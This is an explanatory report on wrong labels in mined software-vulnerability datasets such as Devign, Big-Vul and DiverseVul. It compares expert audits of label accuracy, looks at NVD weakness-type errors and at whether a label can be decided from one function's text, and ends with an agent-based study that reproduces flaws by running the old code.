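# Noisy labels in mined vulnerability datasets and their effect on safety fine-tuning of code models

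## How are vulnerability datasets mined from code commits, and what are they used for?

A vulnerability dataset is a collection of code samples, each labelled as either containing a security flaw or free of one. Researchers use these datasets to train machine-learning models that look for flaws in existing code or write new code. Labelling by hand is slow even for security experts, so most large datasets are mined, meaning that software extracts the examples and their labels automatically from the public histories of open-source projects. Many of the resulting labels are wrong. These errors, called label noise, affect both what a model learns and the tests researchers use to judge it.

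Security fine-tuning, a kind of safety fine-tuning, trains a code-writing model further so that its code contains fewer vulnerabilities. Developers also train general-purpose language models on examples that a person or a program has labeled good or bad, so the faults of vulnerability data are relevant beyond computer security.

### A flaw and its repair

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or take over the machine. Programmers divide their code into functions, named blocks that each do one job. The function below, in the programming language C, copies a name out of a network message. It is a simplified variant of an example in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026).

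```
  void read_name(const unsigned char *message) {
      char name[64];
      int length = message[0];
+     if (length > 64) return;
      memcpy(name, message + 1, length);
      save(name, length);
  }
```

The second line reserves space for 64 characters. The first byte of the message gives the length of the name, which the sender can set to any number up to 255. `memcpy` then copies that many characters. Without the line marked with a plus sign, a sender who gives a length of 200 can cause a buffer overflow, in which the function writes 136 characters past the end of the reserved space, over whatever the program stores next to it. The marked line fixes this by stopping the function if the given length is too large.

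Programmers record such a change as a commit, an entry in the project's history that shows which lines they added and removed, with a short message explaining the change. A commit that repairs a security flaw is called a vulnerability-fixing commit. The history preserves the function before and after the change, so anyone can recover the two versions as a vulnerable/fixed pair. Publicly disclosed flaws usually receive an identifier called a CVE number. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes each one and assigns it a type from the CWE, a catalogue of weaknesses. The overflow above would be CWE-787.

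### From public record to label

According to Nong and colleagues, researchers began using the code changed by a security fix as a proxy for an expert's judgement. This turned labelling into a data engineering problem and made much larger datasets possible. The procedure varies little between datasets, and each step relies on an assumption that can fail.

Mining begins with evidence that a flaw existed. *CVEfixes* (Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen, 2021) presents a tool that downloads all CVE records from the NVD and keeps those that link to a fix. *DIVERSEVUL* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) starts from two websites that track security issues. An easier method is to search commit messages for words such as "injection". These methods assume that the record or keyword points to a real security flaw, which is a poor assumption for keywords. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023)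 describes a commit that only changed the name of a directory, but that an earlier dataset counted as a security fix because its message contained "path" and "fix". For *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019), four professional security researchers reviewed the results of a keyword search and rejected 25,332 of 48,687 commits, slightly more than half. The review took 600 hours of work over two rounds, or about 44 seconds per commit, which is a short time to decide whether a change to the Linux kernel fixes a security flaw.

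The next step is to find the commit that fixed the flaw. An NVD record often gives its identifier. Issue trackers take more interpretation, because developers who discuss a flaw may link to the commit that introduced it as well as the one that fixed it. Chen and colleagues dropped links from comments that contained "introduced" or "first included", and checked by hand every commit that changed ten or more functions. The method assumes that the commit repairs the whole flaw and does nothing else. Bhandari and colleagues concede that both assumptions can fail, because a later commit may have to finish the repair, and some commits, called tangled commits, mix the fix with unrelated changes.

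The software then splits the changed files into functions and labels the old version of every changed function vulnerable. The splitting can go wrong. *MegaVul* (2024), which presents a later dataset of the same type, lists wrongly merged functions among the faults of its predecessor, Big-Vul. The larger problem is the assumption that every changed function contained the flaw. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a commit often fixes one vulnerability and also changes the surrounding code. For example, if the programmer who repaired `read_name` also renamed it, five other functions that use it would have to change too, and all five would be labeled vulnerable.

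GeniXCMS, a content management system, supplies 14,235 of the 50,322 functions in the first release of CVEfixes, more than a quarter, although it is not among the ten projects with the most fixing commits. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the project's code structure may spread each fix over many places. Tangled commits, which mix fixes with unrelated changes, would produce the same pattern. If they are the cause, most of those functions were never vulnerable.

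The new version of each changed function gets the label "safe", and usually so do the unchanged functions in the same files. This assumes that the repair worked and that nobody has overlooked another flaw. No authority can certify the absence of flaws, as Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) note in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, so "safe" usually means only that there was no reason to label the function "vulnerable". For example, the repaired `read_name` never checks that the message is as long as its first byte indicates, so a short message could make it read past the message's end. Whether such a message can ever reach the function depends on other parts of the program.

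### The main datasets

Devign, CVEfixes and DiverseVul follow this procedure with the variations already described. *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) also follows it to build Big-Vul, linking CVE records to code changes on GitHub. Unlike the others, Devign takes its safe examples from functions that the rejected commits changed.

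Zheng, Pujar and colleagues (2021) objected to labelling every changed function as buggy, so in *D2A* they used a static analyser, a tool that looks for flaws in code without running it. They selected commits whose messages resembled descriptions of security fixes and ran the analyser on the program before and after each one. If a warning disappeared, they treated it as a real bug that the commit had fixed. They put a warning in the negative class if it came back in a later version or if the commit had not touched its path through the program. This method relies on the assumptions that a vanished warning means a repaired bug and that a warning nobody ever acted on was a false alarm. Although analysers raise many false alarms, the second assumption can fail because programmers also leave real bugs unfixed for years.

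Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul by merging four earlier collections and relabelling them under stricter rules. A function is labelled vulnerable if it is the only one the commit changed, if the NVD description names it, or if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. These rules left 6,968 functions labelled vulnerable from all four sources together, compared with 18,945 in DiverseVul alone.

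Unlike all of these datasets, Juliet has labels that were decided before the code was written. The US National Security Agency built it to test static analysers, and version 1.3 has 64,099 small test cases in C and C++, according to Black (2018), in *Juliet 1.3 Test Suite*. Each has one function with a deliberate flaw and at least one similar function without it. The labels can still be wrong, and Black reports 96 buffer-overflow cases in the previous version in which nothing overflowed. Chen and colleagues raise the more serious objection that test cases built in isolation miss much of the complexity of flaws in real projects.

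| Dataset | Described by | Origin of the examples | Size | What makes an example "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Zhou and colleagues | Keyword search in four C projects, then manual review | 27,318 functions released, 45.6% vulnerable | A commit judged to be a security fix changed it |
| Big-Vul | Fan and colleagues | CVE records | 188,636 functions, 5.8% vulnerable | A fixing commit changed it |
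| D2A | Zheng and colleagues | Analyser warnings in six projects | 1,295,623 warnings, 1.4% positive | The warning vanished after a bug fix |
| CVEfixes | Bhandari and colleagues | CVE records up to June 2021 | 50,322 functions from 5,495 commits | A fixing commit changed it |
| DiverseVul | Chen and colleagues | Two security issue trackers | 349,437 functions, 5.4% vulnerable | A fixing commit changed it |
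| PrimeVul | Ding and colleagues | Four earlier datasets | 235,768 functions, 3.0% vulnerable | It was the only function changed, or the NVD description points to it |
| Juliet | Black | Artificial test programs | 253,002 functions, 36.8% vulnerable | Its makers put the flaw there |

The function counts for Devign, Big-Vul and Juliet come from Croft and colleagues. The mined datasets also over-represent certain kinds of software. In CVEfixes, the Linux kernel accounts for 973 of 5,365 CVE records, and the tool collects only from projects hosted on three large code-sharing sites.

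### Finding flaws and avoiding them

The older use of these datasets is to train detectors, models that classify code as vulnerable or not. The newer use is security fine-tuning, which typically treats the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function as bad and good examples of how to write it. He and Vechev describe secure code generation as the opposite task to detection, because the model takes a request for secure code as input and outputs the code.

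A label error therefore does different damage in each use. A detector trained on the commit that only changed a directory name learns to treat the harmless old version as vulnerable. If the commit is in a test set, a detector that correctly classifies the old version as safe is marked wrong. A code-writing model trained on the same pair learns to prefer the new directory name. That is unlikely to make its code less secure, but it teaches the model nothing about security, and enough such pairs could teach it stylistic preferences instead of caution.

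Errors in the safe labels also affect detectors differently from models trained on pairs of old and new versions of a function. Untouched functions make up most of the safe examples in Big-Vul and DiverseVul, so a detector is trained on any undiscovered flaws in them as safe code, while training on pairs never uses those functions. If both versions of a changed function contain a second, unnoticed flaw, the "safe" label on the new version is false, which is a problem for detection because it needs each label to be true by itself. The pair is still sound for a method that trains only on the changed lines, since that method only needs the new version to be better than the old one.

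Correctly labeled examples can also be useless for training a model to generate code. He and Vechev discarded genuine fixes that relied on a command specific to the network tool tcpdump, since it wouldn't help a model write code for other programs. They kept 803 pairs, which they had inspected by hand. Audits that count false "vulnerable" labels therefore measure a dataset's problems for vulnerability detection more directly than its problems for code generation.

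### Scoring a detector

Researchers score detectors by comparing their output with the labels of a test set. The invented counts below are for a test set of 1,000 functions, 30 of which are labeled vulnerable, roughly the proportion in PrimeVul.

| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled vulnerable (30) | 12 true positives (TP) | 18 false negatives (FN) |
| Labelled safe (970) | 28 false positives (FP) | 942 true negatives (TN) |

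Precision is the share of alarms that are right, TP / (TP + FP), here 12 of 40 or 0.30. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector finds, TP / (TP + FN), here 12 of 30 or 0.40. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.34. It stays low if either of them is low. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

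MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It ranges from −1, where every answer is wrong, to 1, and guessing scores 0 on average. The detector in the table scores 0.32.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Here it is 95.4%, which is lower than the 97% that a detector would score if it never raised an alarm. The same thing happens with real models. Ding and colleagues trained the code model UniXcoder on Big-Vul and tested it on PrimeVul, where its accuracy was 97.27% and its F1 was 1.94 out of 100. A detector that never raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of 97.32% on that test set.

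Precision and F1 depend on how common vulnerable functions are in the test set. If the detector in the table had the same hit and false alarm rates on a test set of 500 vulnerable and 500 safe functions, its precision would rise from 0.30 to 0.93. When Zhou and colleagues cut the vulnerable share of their test data to 10%, their detector's F1 on the combined projects fell from 73.26 to 27.25, while its accuracy rose slightly. Scores from a nearly balanced dataset such as Devign therefore give little indication of how well a detector would work on ordinary code, where flaws are rare.

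False alarms may matter most to a working programmer. The best model that Chen and colleagues tested in 2023 flagged 3.5% of safe functions as vulnerable, which would mean hundreds of false alarms in a project with tens of thousands of functions. Ding and colleagues therefore proposed a different measure, the share of vulnerable functions that a detector misses when it is set to flag at most 0.5% of safe functions. They also test detectors on pairs containing the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function, and give credit only if the detector classifies both correctly.

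All these scores are calculated as if the labels were correct. If 15 of the 30 functions labelled vulnerable in the table were harmless, a perfect detector would not flag them, and its measured recall would be 0.50. Any real vulnerability it found among the other 970 functions would count as a false alarm.

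## How many labels are wrong when experts check them?

To measure label accuracy, researchers draw a random sample of the functions labelled vulnerable, look up the commit that supposedly fixed each one, and decide whether the function contained a flaw. Four teams published such audits in 2023 and 2024. All of them found many wrong labels in the mined datasets, but they disagree about how many. For Devign, estimates of label accuracy range from 24% to 80%.

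### The four audits

Croft and colleagues sampled 70 functions from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers, each with two to five years of experience in software security, read the whole function, the fixing commit, and any accompanying vulnerability report or analyser warning. Each then judged whether the changed lines were related to the reported flaw, but not whether an attacker could exploit it. They counted doubtful cases as correct, which biases their figures upward. They judged 80% of the sampled labels correct in Devign, 54.3% in Big-Vul, 28.6% in D2A and 100% in Juliet, whose makers planted the flaws on purpose.

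Chen and colleagues checked 50 functions from their own dataset, DiverseVul, and 50 from a pool of three older datasets (Big-Vul, CVEfixes and CrossVul). They judged 60% of the labels correct in the first sample and 36% in the second. Big-Vul had the lowest accuracy, at 25%, but the percentages they give for it imply that they checked only about 32 of its functions and found 8 labeled correctly.

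Ding and colleagues had three people judge each function and took the majority vote. If any of the three was unsure, a senior security expert led a discussion before the vote. The reviewers judged 12 of 50 labels from Devign to be correct, although that dataset's creators had spent 600 hours reviewing commits by hand.

The largest of the four audits appears in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024). Two security researchers reviewed 100 functions from each of three datasets, with a limit of 15 minutes per function, which took more than 150 hours in total. They confirmed a vulnerability in 47 functions from Devign, 39 from Big-Vul and 65 from DiverseVul.

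| Audit | Sample | Raters | Agreement | Devign | Big-Vul | DiverseVul | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | 70 per dataset | 2 | κ = 0.627 | 80% | 54.3% | – | D2A 28.6%, Juliet 100% |
| Chen and colleagues | 50 + 50 | not given | not given | – | 25% | 60% | CVEfixes 51.7%, CrossVul 47.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | 50 per dataset | 3 | majority vote | 24% | – | – | – |
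| Risse and colleagues | 100 per dataset | 2 | 82%, κ = 0.64 | 47% | 39% | 65% | – |

The κ in the table is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the study by Risse and colleagues, two specialists who could see the patch agreed on 82% of 300 functions before discussing them. Their kappa was 0.64, which implies a chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. A kappa of 0.64 counts as substantial agreement on conventional scales, but the specialists still disagreed on about 54 functions.

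### Why audits of the same dataset disagree

Some of the spread is sampling error. If a team checks n functions and accepts a share p of the labels, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For Big-Vul this gives ranges of 43–66% for Croft and colleagues, 29–49% for Risse and colleagues and 10–40% for Chen and colleagues. Neighbouring ranges overlap, so chance could explain a good part of the differences. The two figures for DiverseVul, 60% and 65%, are well within each other's margins. Chance is a less likely explanation for Devign, where the three ranges (71–89%, 37–57% and 12–36%) do not overlap.

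The teams also used different definitions of a vulnerable function. Suppose a function `handle_packet` passes each incoming message to `read_name`, which contains a buffer overflow. An attacker reaches the overflow through `handle_packet`, and a programmer could have put the missing length check there instead. Croft and colleagues were unsure whether such a caller should count as vulnerable, so they accepted the label as correct. The other three teams counted only `read_name` as vulnerable, because `handle_packet` is harmless once `read_name` has its check.

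Other flaws arise only from how several functions work together. In a race condition, for example, two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and interfere with each other. Croft and colleagues accepted the label for a function that was only part of such a flaw. Chen and colleagues rejected it if nobody could recognise the flaw from that function alone, as did Ding and colleagues.

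For Big-Vul, these definitions explain most of the gap between the figures that Croft and colleagues and Chen and colleagues report. Chen and colleagues accepted 25% of the labels. They put another 15.6% in a category for flaws spread over several functions, and 9.4% in a category for functions, including callers, that changed only to fit the fix. Accepting both categories would raise their figure to 50%, close to the 54.3% that Croft and colleagues found.

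The same adjustment doesn't work for Devign. Ding and colleagues attributed 18% of their sample to spread-out flaws and none to changes made to fit a fix, so on the most lenient reading, 42% of their sample was correctly labelled. That is close to the 47% of Risse and colleagues but far below 80%. Ding and colleagues judged the remaining 58% irrelevant to security, mostly because the commit had not fixed a security flaw. Croft and colleagues rejected only 11 of their 70 functions (16%) on comparable grounds.

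The main dispute over Devign seems to be about which commits fix security flaws, rather than which functions contain them. Many bugs can crash a program or leak memory without giving an attacker anything useful, and Devign supplies no CVE numbers that could help settle this. Croft and colleagues judged each label against its source, which for Devign is a commit message found by keyword search. A lenient reader will accept most such messages.

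Croft and colleagues checked only functions labelled vulnerable. Risse and colleagues offer another explanation, mistakenly saying that the check also included functions labelled safe, whose labels are more often right.

The lower figures for Devign look more credible. Two teams reached them separately, and Croft and colleagues counted a label as correct when they were unsure. Ding and colleagues had a reason to judge older datasets harshly because they were presenting a rival one, but under the same rules they accepted 94% of the labels in the set that He and Vechev had inspected by hand.

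### What goes wrong, and how often

Two of the teams sorted the wrong labels by cause. Risse and colleagues match their categories to those of Croft and colleagues by name, but the definitions don't support this matching, so the table below matches the categories by definition.

| Audit | Dataset | Wrong labels | Commit was not a security fix | Structural or clean-up change | Unrelated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
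| Croft and colleagues | Devign | 14 of 70 | 35.7% | 21.4% | 42.9% |
| Croft and colleagues | Big-Vul | 32 of 70 | 46.9% | 28.1% | 25% |
| Croft and colleagues | D2A | 50 of 70 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Risse and colleagues | Devign | 50 of 100 | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Risse and colleagues | Big-Vul | 61 of 100 | 21% | 48% | 31% |
| Risse and colleagues | DiverseVul | 35 of 100 | 3% | 66% | 31% |

These shares are rough. The first row describes 14 functions, and one changed verdict would move a share by seven percentage points.

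Devign labels commit b981289 in QEMU, a computer emulator, as a security fix, but according to Ding and colleagues, it only improved compatibility with an operating system. Another commit labeled as a security fix removed some code that checked for memory leaks. Ding and colleagues suspect that keywords in the commit messages misled the people who reviewed them.

More than a third of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions come from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. Chromium is not hosted primarily on GitHub, and Croft and colleagues found that most of its vulnerability reports led to the wrong commits. D2A relies on both keywords and a static analyser, and over 97% of its warnings carry the analyser's lowest reliability rating. DiverseVul was built from issue trackers where developers discuss security flaws, and Risse and colleagues traced only one of its 35 wrong labels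 to a misidentified fix.

Some wrong labels come from structural and clean-up changes, which a commit makes to harmless functions alongside a real fix. In commit 073c259 to FFmpeg, a collection of tools for audio and video, the flaw was in a function called `init_vlc`. The commit also changed `wma_decode_init`, which calls it, to accommodate the fix, so the dataset labels both vulnerable. Croft and colleagues describe Chromium commit 673ce95, where the flaw arose if code passed "true" for a read-only setting instead of a protected memory object. The programmers also replaced the harmless value "false" with a null pointer elsewhere to avoid confusion. Such changes are the main cause of error in DiverseVul, so finding genuine fixes is not enough to label functions accurately.

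Some labels are wrong because the commit's change to the function was unrelated to the vulnerability. In FFmpeg's commit 8b2fce0, for example, one changed line replaces a number with a named constant of the same value. Chen and colleagues found that 4% of the labels they checked in DiverseVul, and 6% of those in the older datasets, were wrong because the commit had changed only the spacing in the function.

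Most unrelated changes are probably more substantial than a change in spacing. *CleanVul* (Li et al., 2024) sorted the unrelated changes in vulnerability-fixing commits and found that 41.2% were changes to tests and 38.2% were ordinary bug fixes. A filter can easily discard spacing changes, but ordinary bug fixes are harder to catch because the old code was faulty, though not in a way that affected security.

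### Undiscovered flaws labelled safe

None of the four teams measured how often the label "safe" is right. Risse and colleagues studied functions labelled safe, but they asked whether different surrounding code could make those functions vulnerable. A function is labelled safe only because no one has reported a flaw in it, so functions with undiscovered flaws enter the dataset as examples of safe code.

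Contradictions within the datasets reveal a few of these errors. Croft and colleagues found identical functions in Big-Vul with opposite labels. A function was labeled safe because one commit left it unchanged, then labeled vulnerable because a later commit fixed a flaw that had been there all along. About 0.1% of Big-Vul's entries conflict in this way, but a conflict can appear only if somebody later finds the flaw and the dataset contains both records. In Devign, conflicts arise when developers merge a fix from one branch into another with a commit message that doesn't mention security. Combining datasets produces more conflicts, and *VulValidate* (2026) reports 2,210 of them.

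In *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?*, Le, Du and Babar (2024) searched systematically for such errors. They use "latent vulnerability" to mean an earlier version of a function that already contained the flaw a later commit fixed. They used a tool called V-SZZ to trace the lines each fix changed back to the commit that introduced them. If the tracing is right, every version of the function between that commit and the fix was vulnerable.

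One example is an FFmpeg function that used a variable without first giving it a value. The faulty line entered the project 5,121 days, or about 14 years, before the fix. In that time, 258 commits changed the function without touching the line. Devign includes one of the intermediate versions and labels it safe.

From 24,871 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign and Big-Vul, Le and colleagues derived 100,236 latent versions, which are earlier versions presumed to contain the same flaw. Most were in neither dataset, but 5,070 matched functions labelled safe, 4,551 of them in Devign and 519 in Big-Vul. That would make up to 19% of Devign's safe labels wrong, compared with 0.3% of Big-Vul's. Devign's share is probably higher because it takes its safe examples from ordinary commits to the same two projects over many years, so it often includes old versions of functions that were later repaired.

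The 19% is probably too high. Two of the researchers checked 140 latent versions by hand, with a kappa of 0.93, and rejected nine, or 6.4%. In some, V-SZZ had followed the wrong line, for example by matching a line about one video format to a nearly identical line about another. In others, the faulty line was there, but the surrounding code that made it dangerous was not. But the raters compared each version with the flaw that the later commit was supposed to have fixed, and seem to have assumed that this flaw was real. If only 47% of Devign's vulnerable labels are correct, as Risse and colleagues found, then many of these supposed flaws never existed, and the share of wrong safe labels falls below 10%.

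The tracing may also be less reliable than the 6.4% suggests. *VulContextBench* (2026) describes an audit of 307 labels naming the commit that introduced a vulnerability. V-SZZ had produced many of them and people had checked others by hand, but only 111 passed. This test was stricter, because it also required that an attacker could reach the flaw at the named commit. The most common error was naming the commit that last edited the line. A wrong starting commit can still lead to genuine latent versions, as Le and colleagues note, but it can make the period of vulnerability look too long or too short.

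The method also misses any flaw that nobody has fixed. An unknown number of undiscovered flaws therefore remain in the safe class.

### Wrong weakness types in the NVD

A function can be correctly labelled as vulnerable but assigned the wrong type of weakness. Mined datasets usually copy the type from the NVD. Such errors matter when researchers select examples by type, as He and Vechev did when they limited their dataset to nine CWE entries.

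Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, compared the NVD's CWE labels with the code for 15,556 vulnerabilities disclosed between 2017 and 2026. That is too many to check by hand, so they built a tool from language models. Its first part, the Classifier, reads the public description, the fix and the relevant code, and summarises the flaw under headings such as root cause, trigger and impact. It then looks for the best match among 842 CWE entries summarised in the same way. The researchers took the CWE summaries from the CWE catalogue and did not train the tool on NVD labels, because doing so would have taught it to repeat the errors they were looking for.

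A mismatch can occur even when the NVD's label is defensible, because CWE entries overlap and some are broader versions of others. The second part of the tool, the Arbitrator, examines each mismatch and sorts it into one of three categories: the NVD's label is defensible, the evidence contradicts it, or it is correct and the Classifier was wrong. The Arbitrator runs on a model from a different company than the Classifier's.

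Nong and colleagues tested the two parts separately. They tested the Classifier on 100 vulnerabilities for which two of them agreed that the NVD's label was clearly right. The Classifier chose the same label in 85 cases and a defensible one in another 7. The same underlying model, given a single prompt and no tools, matched only 46. This test was probably easier than the real task, because the researchers had removed every case with an ambiguous or contested label. They tested the Arbitrator on 50 labels that the NVD had later revised and that they had confirmed were wrong, and on 50 disagreements in which they had confirmed that the NVD was right. The Arbitrator gave the correct verdict in 90 of the 100 cases. It was right 98% of the time when it judged a label wrong, but it caught only 84% of the wrong labels.

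| Verdict on the NVD's label | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly matches the code | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| Overlaps with the better label | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| Defensible alternative | 990 | 6.36% |
| Contradicted by the evidence | 564 | 3.63% |
| Correct, and the Classifier was wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

Most of the NVD labels that don't match in the first row are still correct or defensible, so the row doesn't show that half of the NVD's labels are wrong. Some could never have matched, because the Classifier never assigns certain very general entries, such as "improper input validation", which the catalogue's maintainers discourage or prohibit as labels for individual vulnerabilities. These entries make up over 16% of the NVD's assignments.

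Two of the researchers then reviewed all 564 contradicted labels by hand, with a kappa of 0.87, and confirmed that 434 were wrong, or 2.8% of the whole set. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the Arbitrator misses some wrong labels and nobody reviewed the exact matches. It is still far below the error rates for functions labelled vulnerable.

The most common error, in 23.1% of confirmed cases, was naming a consequence of the flaw instead of its cause. Another 21.3% named the wrong type of flaw within the right family. The NVD recorded CVE-2022-1160, a flaw in the text editor Vim, as a write past the end of a buffer, but a runtime memory checker had reported a read, and the fix prevents a read. A dataset of out-of-bounds writes built from NVD records would include this flaw by mistake.

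Contradicted labels were about as common among vulnerabilities rated critical (3.45%) as among those rated medium (3.67%), so choosing only serious vulnerabilities would not avoid these errors. The type of weakness makes more difference. The share was 11.94% for heap-based buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error.

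## Can a label be settled by reading a function, or must the code be run?

The experts who carried out these audits could consult the fixing commit and the rest of the program. Most detectors are given neither, and even a correct label can be impossible to determine from a function's text alone. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published at leading venues between 2020 and 2024, and in 88% of them the model had to classify a function using only that text.

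### What a single function leaves out

The audit by Risse and colleagues confirmed that 151 functions were vulnerable. The two reviewers then considered whether anyone could identify each flaw from the function alone, and concluded that nobody could in any of the 151 cases. They agreed on 98% of these judgements before discussing them (κ = 0.96), far more often than on whether the functions were vulnerable.

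DiverseVul includes a function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, `ResizeOutputTensors`, which divides the size of an array by `num_splits`, a number that its caller supplies. If the number is zero, the program crashes. The function does not rule out zero, but the crash cannot happen if every caller does. Although the flaw has a CVE number, a reader would have to check the rest of the program to confirm that it is real.

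| What the reader needs to know | Big-Vul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| How another function behaves | 19 | 20 | 34 |
| What values the callers pass in | 16 | 22 | 26 |
| A global variable or build setting | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| How the program defines a data type | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The system on which the program runs | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All vulnerable functions | 39 | 47 | 65 |

Nearly all the missing information is in other functions. One exception is in the JasPer project, where a build setting determines whether the compiler includes the faulty line.

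Risse and colleagues also took 30 functions labelled safe from each dataset and tried to invent a program around each one that would make it vulnerable. They succeeded for 82 of the 90. This is less surprising than it sounds, since nearly any C function that takes a pointer will crash if a caller passes an invalid one. The result does not measure how often safe labels are wrong.

The result for the 151 vulnerable functions also depends on a strict standard, because the reviewers asked for certainty. It shows that the function alone isn't enough to be sure of the label, but a guess based on it could still be useful. Many programmers would find an unchecked division suspicious, for example, and a detector that flags it may be right more often than not.

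Studies that ask a looser question get lower figures. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, gave a language model the text of 138 vulnerable functions, each with a summary of its flaw, and asked whether the text was enough for a verdict. The model classified 99 (71.7%) as needing outside evidence, most often the code of a function that the labelled function calls. A detector could probably settle fewer than the other 28% from their text alone, because it would not have the summaries, which make the flaws easier to recognise.

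*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a language model and a static analyser to trace 1,000 flaws to their root causes. The fix touched several functions in 40.8% of cases, but the code needed to explain the flaw spanned several functions in 70.3%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) report the lowest figure, 24.3% of 769 vulnerabilities, in *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities*. They counted a flaw only if the code to be repaired and the line where the program goes wrong were in different functions. `ResizeOutputTensors` would not count if the missing check belongs just above the division, even though a reader would still need to know what the callers do. Their figure therefore measures where flaws are located and is of little use for judging how much code a reader needs to see.

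Supplying more code can make the relevant lines harder to find. Sun and colleagues describe a function with 67 direct callers and callees, only one of which mattered to its flaw.

### Wrong labels and undecidable labels

Correcting a wrong label improves the dataset. But an undecidable label, one that can't be confirmed or refuted from the code supplied with it, may well be true, so changing it to "safe" could introduce an error. If the label is kept, the model trains on code that doesn't show why it was labeled vulnerable, and may instead learn some harmless pattern that happens to be there.

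Whether a label is undecidable depends on how much code comes with it. In *MONO*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked how many vulnerabilities remain undecidable when the reader can search the whole program. They started from MegaVul, used a language model to drop cases with no convincing security fix, and had two language-model agents investigate 5,573 of the remaining CVEs. The first agent read the fix and tried to trace the flaw to its cause. When it needed code it didn't have, such as the definition of a function or the places where a variable gets its value, it requested that code. The second agent turned each request into a query for a static analyser. The agents had at most eight rounds per CVE.

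They found a root cause for 4,467 CVEs, and in 89% of these the cause lay at least partly outside the patched function. They ran out of rounds on the other 1,106. The researchers read 100 of these failures and blamed the tools for 16. They judged the other 84 undecidable, which gives the estimate for the whole set:

(1,106 / 5,573) × 0.84 = 0.167, or 16.7%

The largest group of undecidable cases, a third, depends on what happens when the program runs. For example, the fix for CVE-2022-20500 catches an error that could make a system restart endlessly. The old code passed the error to its caller, which is ordinary practice in Java. Reading that code doesn't reveal that the error could cause restarts. In another quarter of the cases, the code breaks a rule that the developers never wrote down, such as that a certain kind of account should have no email address.

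About a fifth are checks that may be unnecessary. One patch in Devign adds a bounds check before a call to `decode_q_branch`. It is very hard to prove that the call would read too far without the check, so the patch could be a repair or just a precaution. Roughly a tenth depend on outside knowledge, such as how a particular hardware device formats its data.

The estimate of 16.7% is rough. Gao and colleagues concede that some failures reflect the limits of their agents. In one case, a vague hint in the CVE description misled the agents, and after the researchers removed it, the agents needed only two rounds. Stronger models would probably resolve more cases. About 9.5% of the patches counted as undecidable were optimisations or new features that should never have had a CVE number. These patches were mislabelled, and excluding them lowers the estimate to about 15%.

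However, a detector has a harder task than these agents did, because it sees only the old code. The agents could see the fix, and experts still rejected their root cause in 8 of 50 cases that the agents had marked as solved with high confidence. The share of cases that can't be decided is likely to be larger for a detector.

### Running the old program

Reading a function cannot always settle its label, and running the code provides a different kind of evidence. Nong and colleagues' survey of vulnerability data ranks evidence by what it establishes. A label records that somebody considered the function vulnerable. A patch shows that a developer changed the code to address a problem. An input that triggers the flaw demonstrates it, and anyone can rerun the input to check. Such inputs are scarce, and the survey cites a finding that 78.9% of CVEs have no public one.

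*VulValidate*, published in October 2026, describes an attempt to produce them in bulk. The researchers had an AI agent running on Claude Opus 5.0 attack all 35,849 functions that they counted as labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul.

The agent first rebuilds the old program. It finds the last version before the fixing commit and recovers the compiler and libraries needed to build it. It also compares the dataset's copy of the function with the original, because some datasets contain only fragments.

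It then forms a hypothesis about which line is at fault, what an attacker would have to control, and how to reach the line from outside. For the `read_name` function from the start of this report, the suspect line is the `memcpy` call, and the attacker needs a first byte above 64. The hypothesis must also include an oracle, which is a way to decide whether something has gone wrong. For `read_name`, a memory checker that reports writes outside the reserved space would work. For a flaw in access control, the oracle would have to detect that the program had let in the wrong user.

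The agent then searches for an input that triggers the suspected vulnerability. After each attempt, it checks whether the function ran, whether the suspect line ran, and whether the oracle reported a violation. If the function never ran, the agent looks for another way to reach it. If the function ran but skipped the suspect line, the agent changes the input. If the line ran but the oracle reported no violation, the agent may need a different oracle. When feasible, the agent attacks the whole program through its public interface. Otherwise, it compiles the function separately and calls it from a small test program, which must make the same checks as the real callers.

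Once an input works, the agent runs it on the vulnerable and fixed versions:

y_v = O(d[f_v], x, e) and y_f = O(d[f_f], x, e)

Here f_v and f_f are the function before and after the fix, d is the program that calls it, x is the saved input, e is the environment and O is the oracle. Only the source code version should change, so a difference between y_v and y_f points to the fix.

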